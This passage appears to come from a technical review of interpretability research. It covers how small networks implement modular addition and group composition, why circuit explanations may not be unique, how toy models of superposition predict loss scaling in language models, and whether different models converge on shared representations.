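Networks with a high attention rate mostly learned the Clock, and those with a low rate mostly learned the Pizza. The switch was sharp, and it happened at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the linear layers gain more from extra width than attention does, which favors the Pizza. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two algorithms.

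Scaling can mislead someone who relies on mechanisms to make forecasts. Suppose a researcher fully understands a narrow Clock network, then trains a wider one on the same data with the same attention rate. The wider network may learn the Pizza algorithm instead. In that case, a forecast that it would still get every answer right would be correct, but a forecast based on the Clock circuit would be wrong about the mechanism and about which questions have the narrowest margin.

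Some networks found solutions other than the Clock and the Pizza. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test of whether they arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

Other evidence suggests more regularity. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which modular addition produced a circular structure. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports wave-shaped weights even with a different training algorithm from the usual one. The test's strictness may explain part of the gap, since a network fails if the main patterns in its embeddings each mix several waves.

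### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished strong from weak universality in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

They tested both on group composition. The elements of a group can be represented as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. Most groups have several basic representations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adding up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. For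 modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the Clock.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, from four random starting points each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. In 50 further runs on the shuffles of five cards, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them, most often two, but never the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, even though they had more parameters. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. On their account, someone who studied one network could predict what kind of circuit the next would learn, but not which representations it would contain.

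### The same networks, a different algorithm

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for shuffles of five and six cards and found a different algorithm. In their account, a neuron might detect whether a particular card reaches place 5 after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves the card to some place, and the second moves whatever card is in a certain place to place 5, so the card gets there only if these two places are the same. Each place has its own number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The neuron adds the number for one place and subtracts the number for the other, so its total input is zero only when the places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of card and final place, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

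Such a neuron responds the same way to every shuffle within a set, and mathematicians call these sets cosets. Across 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, the responses of more than 99.2 percent of neurons depended mainly on the input's coset.

This account also made a prediction that the matrix account did not. If all that matters is whether a total is zero, a negative total is as informative as a positive one, but ReLU discards negative totals, so replacing ReLU with an absolute value in the trained networks should improve them. This change raised average accuracy from 99.99 to 100 percent and lowered the loss, a measure of error. As the account also predicted, flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both made no difference.

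Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account too. For example, the network's scores track the diagonal sums, but the number of cosets that two shuffles share also tracks them. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Although both teams had a tiny network, every possible input and well-understood mathematics, they reached different conclusions. Researchers comparing large models have none of these advantages, so claims that two such models share an algorithm deserve more caution.

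### One algorithm at a more abstract level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that earlier studies described different implementations of a single algorithm. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone find a number from its remainders. Suppose the sum of two numbers modulo 91 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers below 91 that fit the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the sum is 10.

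The theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors, but 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each circle corresponds to a wave of one frequency, and a neuron tuned to that frequency is active only when the answer is in its approximate coset. Neurons tuned to other frequencies respond to other sets, and the right answer is the number in all of these sets. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to calculate which sets contain the answer. The coset circuits for shuffles are exact versions of the same idea.

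A description this general might fit anything, but it yields a numerical prediction. The number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n. By their theorem, m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ρ is the required probability of success and δ is the lead that the right answer must have over every wrong one, as a share of the highest possible score. For an even chance of a 10 percent lead, this gives four frequencies for a modulus of 59 and eight for 5,900. Trained networks followed a logarithmic curve closely as the researchers varied the modulus over several orders of magnitude.

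Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception to the prediction, because they learn a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues can produce this change but don't know why it happens. They tested only modular addition themselves, and their extension to all groups is a conjecture.

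In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, most of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Another design, which kept the two inputs separate before the first layer of neurons, produced a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. They count this as part of the same family because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc.

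The dispute is partly about how much two networks can differ and still count as running the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly a network's output scores respond to changes in either input. Their typical Pizza network got 99 percent on this measure and their typical Clock network got 33 percent, a large difference even if both networks contain a disc.

### One network, several explanations

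Even for a single network, researchers may find several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the field's own tests.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like their steps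 under intervention. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had only one. Training on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions. This is somewhat encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues tested nothing close to a language model. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

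Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. This is reasonable for the network at hand, but two explanations can make the same predictions for every input to that network and different predictions about what will happen when it grows or trains for longer. A researcher who picks one arbitrarily has no reason to trust its forecast over the other's. Further experiments can sometimes distinguish the two, as the absolute-value test did for the card shuffles, but someone has to think of the right experiment.

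Analysts' choices add to the problem. In the preregistered study *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used a published software library to find the circuits that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". Mahale varied seven choices analysts must make, such as how to remove a component and how to measure the damage, using only settings from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered and how many components were involved.

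Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to many components in early layers, and the next most common to a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered just which layers mattered, the statements still differed 27 percent of the time. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often, so the method finds something real. Mahale studied one model, one task and one library, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit.

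When researchers compare the circuits found in an old and a new model, a difference may come from the analysis rather than the models. They need to use the same analysis settings for both, and to know how much the circuit found in one model varies when those settings change.

### What the shared level predicts

Whether networks learn the same algorithm depends on how closely researchers describe it. For modular addition, the evidence looks like this:

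| Level of description | Do trained networks share it? | What it predicts for a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact neurons and frequencies | No, they vary with the random starting point | Little, until someone looks inside |
| Clock or Pizza | It varies with width and attention, though this is disputed | Which questions have the narrowest margin |
| Waves that pick out approximate cosets | Yes, in all the architectures that McCracken and colleagues tested | Roughly how many frequencies it will use, and what to look for |
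| Correct answers | Yes, in fully trained networks | Accuracy on the same task |

The widely shared description in the third row can still be proved wrong. It predicts how many frequencies a network will use and that researchers should find waves, which a standard mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, can detect. It doesn't predict which frequencies the network will use or where to find the neurons. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, it may also predict some weaknesses. They found that neurons in both Clock and Pizza networks respond most strongly when the inputs are close together on the relevant circle, so pairs that are far apart should give a weaker signal in both. The torus design did not have this pattern, so this prediction depends on the architecture.

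A language model learns modular addition along with everything else. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. The small networks were a good guide in one respect, since the language model also has a compact addition circuit that researchers can find. But extrapolating directly from them might have led someone to expect a circle of twelve for months and another of seven for weekdays, whereas the shared circuit works in decimal. A network trained only to add modulo 12 has no ordinary arithmetic to reuse, so studying it can't show which existing mechanisms a language model will apply to a new task.

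## Toy models of superposition tested on large language models

A language model has to represent a very large number of features in activations with at most a few thousand dimensions, while a network that only adds numbers needs very few features. Another kind of toy model studies this shortage of dimensions without a task such as addition. It leads to a numerical prediction about wider networks, which researchers have compared with language models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

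### The 2022 model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each of the n numbers in the list x is the strength of one feature. On any given input most of them are zero, and the rest are random values between 0 and 1. The compressed version has only m numbers, with m smaller than n. The weight matrix W has one column wᵢ for each feature, which is that feature's direction. The network computes the compressed version h = Wx and rebuilds the list with the same directions:

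x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

For a single feature i, this comes to

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which is whatever the other active features add because their directions overlap with wᵢ. The ReLU removes negative interference. A negative bias bᵢ can cancel small positive interference too, but it also shrinks the signal. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, and errors on important features count for more.

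*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example of why sharing a dimension can reduce error. A network has one dimension for two features. Each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores feature 1 perfectly and ignores feature 2, it is wrong whenever feature 2 is on, so its average squared error is p. The network could instead give the features opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then means that feature 1 is on, and a negative h means that feature 2 is on. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network misses both, which gives an average squared error of 2p². If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, the error is 0.05 when the network ignores one feature and 0.005 when the two share the dimension.

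Sharing works here because the ReLU can separate positive from negative values. The best linear reconstruction explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network could recover almost without error.

The trained networks showed the same pattern. When features were often active, a network represented only the m most important ones, each in its own dimension. When features were rarely active, it represented more than m of them in overlapping directions. The change between these arrangements was abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a phase change.

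### The shapes that features form

The overlapping directions often formed regular shapes. Some pairs of features pointed in opposite directions, as in the example, and some groups of three formed a triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart. In a triangle, each pair has an overlap of −1/2, so one active feature causes only negative interference in the other two, which the ReLU removes. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

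Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here the sum includes the feature itself, so a feature that overlaps with no other gets 1. Each feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each in a triangle gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Features in the trained networks clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The arrangements resemble solutions to the problem of how electrons spread over a sphere, though the researchers considered their detailed catalogue of shapes tentative.

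Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, that the original experiments covered only networks that had unlimited training data and were too small to fit it.

### How interference changes with width

The simplest prediction about scale needs no training at all. Take two unit vectors u and v that point in random directions in m dimensions. Rotate the space so that v lies along the first axis. The overlap u·v is then just the first coordinate of u. The squares of all m coordinates of u add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/m on average. Therefore

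average of (u·v)² = 1/m

and a typical overlap is 1/√m. That is about 0.032 when m is 1,000 and about 0.016 when m is 4,000, so a network four times as wide has half as much overlap. Interference from several unrelated features adds up like random steps. With 20 others active at full strength, it is typically about 0.14 in the narrower network and 0.07 in the wider one.

Training can do little to improve on this when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For n unit vectors, the average squared overlap can't be lower than

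(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum mean squared overlap between features is 0.00098, compared with 0.001 for random directions. Finding that the mean squared overlap in a real model shrinks as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, is therefore weak evidence that training arranged the features in any particular way.

### From interference to a scaling law

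As language models grow, their average error in predicting text, the loss, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Researchers found these curves by fitting them to measured losses. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tried to derive one from the toy model.

They gave the features different frequencies, as words have in real text. Their larger experiments had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled how much superposition a network had, without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. A negative value pushed every feature's vector toward length 1, so the network kept all the features, while a positive value made it drop many of them.

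With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the m most frequent features and ignores the others. Its loss is then the total frequency of the ignored features, multiplied by their average squared strength of 4/3:

L ≈ (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over all features ranked below m

How the loss falls with width m depends heavily on the data. If the frequency of the feature ranked i falls as 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the list of features is very long, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.5, doubling the width removes 29 percent of the loss. Other patterns of frequency don't give a power law.

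With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the error comes from overlap. If only feature j is active, the output for feature i is off by roughly wᵢ·wⱼ, which adds about (wᵢ·wⱼ)² to the squared error. Squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues tried three very different patterns of feature frequency and measured exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05. These networks also had lower losses than networks of the same width with weak superposition.

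The rule fails if a few features are much more common than the rest. Only about m²/2 directions can keep equally small overlaps with one another, and the network packs the rarer features closer together. When α is above about 1.5, the exponent rises from 1 to roughly 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this pattern in their networks and partially explained it, but did not derive the value of α at which the exponent starts to rise.

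### The test on open language models

Liu and colleagues then studied OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four families of language models whose weights are public. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and used the token's row in the output head as the feature's direction. The output head is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token.

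Tokens far outnumber dimensions, yet every token had a row of clearly nonzero length, which the researchers interpreted as strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, in the range where the toy model's loss is proportional to 1/m. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were so noisy that the researchers didn't fit a line to them.

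For the loss itself, they measured each model on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^α + L₀

where α now stands for the exponent of the loss. L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on the model's size, mostly because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Each combination of model family and text collection had its own L₀, while C and α were the same for all of them, so the fit had 18 free numbers. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would thus remove about 47 percent of the size-dependent loss, compared with 50 percent if the exponent were exactly 1.

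DeepMind's Chinchilla models provided a rougher check. Their loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying these exponents implies that loss is inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.88 ± 0.06. Both estimates of this exponent are near 1, but each is below it by about twice its margin of error or more.

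The larger of these models are usually deeper as well as wider, but the toy model has nothing corresponding to a transformer's layers. Liu and colleagues assume that developers roughly balance the loss from limited width against the loss from limited depth, so that the two fall together. They expect this assumption to stop being a good approximation above about 70 billion parameters, where developers mostly add layers.

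Shi and colleagues object that the test covers only a small part of each model. It uses tokens as a stand-in for features and measures only the output head, so it misses any overlap in the middle layers, where a model would represent concepts such as a user's intentions. The fit therefore supports an account of how the head works, but it does not show why the whole network's loss falls.

Using tokens as the features also leaves open whether a wider model represents new concepts, which matters for forecasting. Under weak superposition, a wider model represents features that a narrower one dropped, so it may contain concepts that researchers could not have found in its predecessor. Under strong superposition, the narrower model already represents all the features, and extra width mainly reduces the interference between them. Researchers can't tell from the output head which case holds for concepts,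 because the head has one row for each token in the vocabulary at any model width.

### When interference helps

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats interference as noise that a network arranges its features to minimize. Language models don't entirely fit this account. Researchers have found that related features in these models cluster together, and that the months of the year are arranged in a circle.

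Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, traced the difference to correlations between features. The original experiments used mostly independent features and tried only simple correlations between pairs. Prieto and colleagues trained the same ReLU network on real text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The researchers therefore knew the true features, and the words occurred together as they do in ordinary writing.

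In these networks interference often improved the reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, and their directions overlapped, so an active "December" raised the output for "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly canceled, so a passage that named every month didn't produce a false "Christmas". "Beatles" was too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself, and the network could barely reconstruct it when no other word was active. In 81 percent of the passages that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. When a similar passage didn't mention the band, the ReLU and a negative bias still removed the signal from the other words.

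Sharing directions in this way also requires smaller weights. Giving each of n features its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about n, while projecting correlated features onto m shared directions requires only m. Weight decay and a narrow layer therefore both favor the correlated arrangement. In the trained network, the months formed a circle, as they do in language models.

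The two kinds of interference can occur in the same network. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. Frequency and correlation therefore affect which words a linear probe could find.

Width also changes the shapes. The ReLU network arranged twelve features with cyclic correlations in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, it gave each feature its own. Among the words, the structure of the months disappeared at a smaller width than that of the Roman numerals. A circle of months found in a narrow network might therefore not appear in a wider one, even if both were trained on the same text.

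Other circles form because a network needs them for its calculation. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so there are no correlations to exploit, but the network still needs the cosine and sine of each number's angle to calculate the answer. Prieto and colleagues removed over 90 percent of the dimensions in a network trained on modular addition, keeping only the directions that held these values, and it still got 94 percent of its answers right. Removing only those directions reduced its accuracy to 3 percent. They found much the same in a network that had learned the coordinates of American cities and judged their relative positions. A circle that a network needs for its calculation should be more likely to persist in a wider network than one that only saves space, but these experiments didn't test that.

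The word networks have only one hidden layer and reconstruct their input instead of predicting text. Prieto and colleagues also have no complete mathematical account of when each kind of interference dominates.

### Why the shapes occur

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explained the original shapes with a single matrix, F = WWᵀ. The more familiar matrix WᵀW lists the overlap of every pair of features, but renumbering the features changes its pattern and leaves F the same. F stretches certain directions without rotating them, and features interfere only if they share directions that F stretches by the same factor.

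Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the line by 2. For features of length 1, each feature's share of a dimension is 1 divided by its stretch factor, or 2/3 for the hand signs and 1/2 for the sides of the coin. The shares add up to 3, so the features use all three dimensions.

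Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks, each with 1,024 equally important features, varying the width from 16 to 512 and how rare the features were. In nearly all the networks, the shares added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. They proved that if the sum is exact, the features split into groups that don't interfere with one another, and the directions within each group spread evenly through that group's subspace. All the shapes from 2022 are arrangements of this kind.

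So far they have verified this full use of the space only in toy networks. The calculation works on any weight matrix, so researchers could run it on the output heads of small and large language models. For concepts in the middle layers, they would first need to know the features' directions, and sparse autoencoders don't always find the same directions from one training run to the next. Other toy models also give reason for caution. Shi and colleagues review work by Scherlis and colleagues, who used a quadratic model instead of one with ReLUs. Its features often formed one large block where the ReLU network would have formed several small shapes.

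### The other predictions

In the 2022 work, Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with fewer neurons than features to output the absolute value of each feature, and the features shared neurons. Later experiments made it less clear when this happens. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network did better than one that handled 50 perfectly. The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed a term in the task that mixed the features together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that features did share neurons, with 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, when the training objective penalized the fourth power of each error. With ordinary squared error, the network handled only half the features. Language models train on a different objective from either of these, so the results don't settle how much language models compute with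 shared neurons.

Superposition also offers a possible explanation for adversarial examples. If a small change to an input activates many features at once, their tiny overlaps can add up and produce a wrong answer. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues later attacked small synthetic networks with as many dimensions as features, where features don't have to overlap, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The evidence in deep networks is less direct, and two studies disagree on whether training a network to resist attacks reduces the number of features it represents.

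Elhage and colleagues also expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, because such models can have many neurons that each serve a single feature and stay idle most of the time. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. A test would be useful because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and the models Liu and colleagues examined are not.

| Prediction | Status | Evidence so far |
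|---|---|---|
| Networks represent more features than dimensions | Confirmed for tokens | Every token has a direction in the output heads of four model families |
| Overlap and loss fall as width grows | Confirmed approximately | Noisy overlaps in the output head; exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the loss |
| Interference is noise that training minimizes | Revised | It can help when features are correlated |
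| Features form regular shapes | Revised | Explained in toy networks; correlated words form circles and clusters instead |
| Neurons respond to several things because space is short | Revised | This also happens in some networks with enough room for every feature |
| Networks switch abruptly between dropping and sharing features | Untested at scale | Toy networks only |
| Networks compute with shared neurons | Untested at scale | Depends on the training objective in toy networks |
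| Superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack | Untested at scale | Toy networks and image classifiers |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Untested | No direct test found |

### Mechanistic evidence or one more fitted curve?

The exponent of 0.91 is behavioral evidence because it comes from measured losses, and fitting it doesn't depend on the theory of superposition. Other mechanisms may give the same exponent. Song and colleagues proposed a model in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors. These errors average out as the network gets wider, and the loss also falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues reply that this model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their data require. Even so, an exponent near 1 isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

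The comparison was still a test, because it could have failed. Token frequencies fall with an exponent near 1, where weak superposition predicts that extra width would barely reduce the loss. The measured losses contradict this if tokens are the right features. Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps in the weights, which is evidence about the mechanism. But they did not intervene on the mechanism, so they showed only that overlap and loss fall together.

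Researchers could intervene by training language models of the same width with different degrees of superposition and checking whether those with more superposition have a lower loss, as in the toy networks. Liu and colleagues cite nGPT, an architecture that keeps activations and weight rows at a fixed length and trains faster. They interpret this as a benefit of superposition, but fixing the lengths may help for other reasons. Researchers could also train models on text where token frequencies fall with an exponent of 1.75. The loss should then fall faster than 1/m, with an exponent of up to 1.5, which a curve fitted only to ordinary text would give no reason to expect. Shi and colleagues call for tests of this kind, and the highest of their six levels of evidence requires correct predictions about interventions that were not used to build the account.

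Unlike the fitted curve, the toy model gives a forecaster a reason to expect the trend to change. If limited width causes much of the loss, a model that grows mainly by adding layers should depart from the 1/m curve. Liu and colleagues can't predict by how much, because they have no equation for depth. They also caution that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning.

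## Whether different models converge on the same representations

Two models can predict text equally well and still represent concepts differently. If representations become more similar as models get stronger, a concept that researchers locate in today's model should be represented near many of the same concepts in the next one, and findings about mechanisms would carry over with less work. Several groups have tested this since 2024, and much of their disagreement is about how to define similarity.

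Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the models may have different widths, and even models of the same width can store the same information along different axes. Instead, researchers run the same inputs through both models and compare how each model's activations are arranged relative to one another. For example, they check whether two sentences with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

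### Two kinds of similarity score

Nearest-neighbor overlap considers only which inputs are close to which. For each input i, a researcher lists the k inputs with the most similar activations in model A, N_A(i), and makes the same list for model B, N_B(i). The score is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose two invented models each place six words along a line:

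| Position | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Near −1 | cat, dog | cat, dog |
| Near 0 | rose, tulip | car, truck |
| Near 1 | car, truck | rose, tulip |

With k = 1, every word's nearest neighbor in both models is its partner, so the overlap is 1. But animals are closer to flowers in one model and closer to vehicles in the other.

Global scores take every pair of inputs into account. A common one is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let K_ij be the inner product of model A's activations for inputs i and j, after subtracting the average activation, and let L_ij be the same for model B. Then

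CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs. Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score. For the six words, the top of the fraction is 4 and the bottom is 16, so the CKA is about 0.25. The same two models are therefore identical on one score and rather different on the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

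*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks trained with different goals, or even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks that learn enough from either should arrive at a similar model of the world that produced both.

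Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training goal and data. Models that did well on a broad set of vision tasks placed mostly the same images near each other, while weak models varied much more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions, measuring how often images that are neighbors in a vision model have captions that are neighbors in a language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Language models that matched more closely also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

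One explanation for convergence is that each additional task a network is trained to do leaves it fewer ways to represent the data. Also, if there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express it than a small one, so large networks should end up with the same one. If both arguments are right, each generation of models should resemble the next more closely than it resembles the previous one. But the second argument assumes a single best solution. In the modular addition experiments, extra width moved networks from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm, and both can give the right answers.

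Further training can also reduce the match. CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, matched the language models especially well, but the match weakened after CLIP was trained further to sort images into fixed categories. The same might happen to language models, since their post-training also concentrates on particular kinds of problem.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave 67 language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. They compared the models using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tabulates how similar a model's activations are for every pair of concepts and then correlates these tables between models. Models that named over 70 percent of the concepts correctly had similar tables, while the tables of models that named fewer than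 half varied more. Models whose tables were closer to that of Meta's LLaMA3-70B also did better on a range of other language tasks (a correlation of 0.83). Larger models tend to do better on such tasks and to resemble a 70-billion-parameter model more, so size may explain much of this correlation.

### Larger models look more alike by chance

Similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to width and depth. For random activations with d numbers per input, CKA similarity computed on n inputs averages about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 when d is 100 and 0.80 when d is 4,000. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width. Nearest-neighbor overlap hardly has this problem, because its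 chance level with k neighbors is k/(n − 1) at any width.

Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest score that arises by chance is usually higher among 2,304 pairs than among 144, so depth affects the reported score.

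Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the images in order, shuffle the captions so that the pairs no longer belong together, and calculate the score again. They repeat this hundreds of times and find the threshold t that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. Suppose two narrow models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two wide ones score 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the wide models looked more alike only because of their width. To correct for depth, the researchers apply each shuffle to all the layers and record the highest shuffled score, so that the threshold reflects the same search.

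Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of test as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global score, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which inputs were neighbors but not on the distances between them, even at close range. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighborhoods. The two invented models above fit this claim perfectly, although their overall arrangements differ.

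Extending the uncorrected CKA curve to the next generation of models would have overestimated their similarity. The corrected evidence supports a narrower forecast, that inputs today's models represent close together will probably still be close together in a stronger model. Gröger and colleagues don't know why these neighborhoods converge when the overall arrangement doesn't.

### Broad categories and fine detail

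Even the agreement on neighbors may be coarse. The standard test uses 1,024 images with captions, so an input's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1 percent of the collection. Two photographs may count as neighbors only because the collection has nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much larger collections. With ten neighbors, the overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million images. With one neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

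Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbors are reasonable, but they don't match. When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1 percent as neighbors in every collection, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the detail within them differently.

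They also found that agreement rises with language-model capability but levels off for recent models, which is a reason not to extrapolate the original trend. Their results are more encouraging for predicting one language model from another, because agreement between models trained on the same kind of data persisted as the collection grew.

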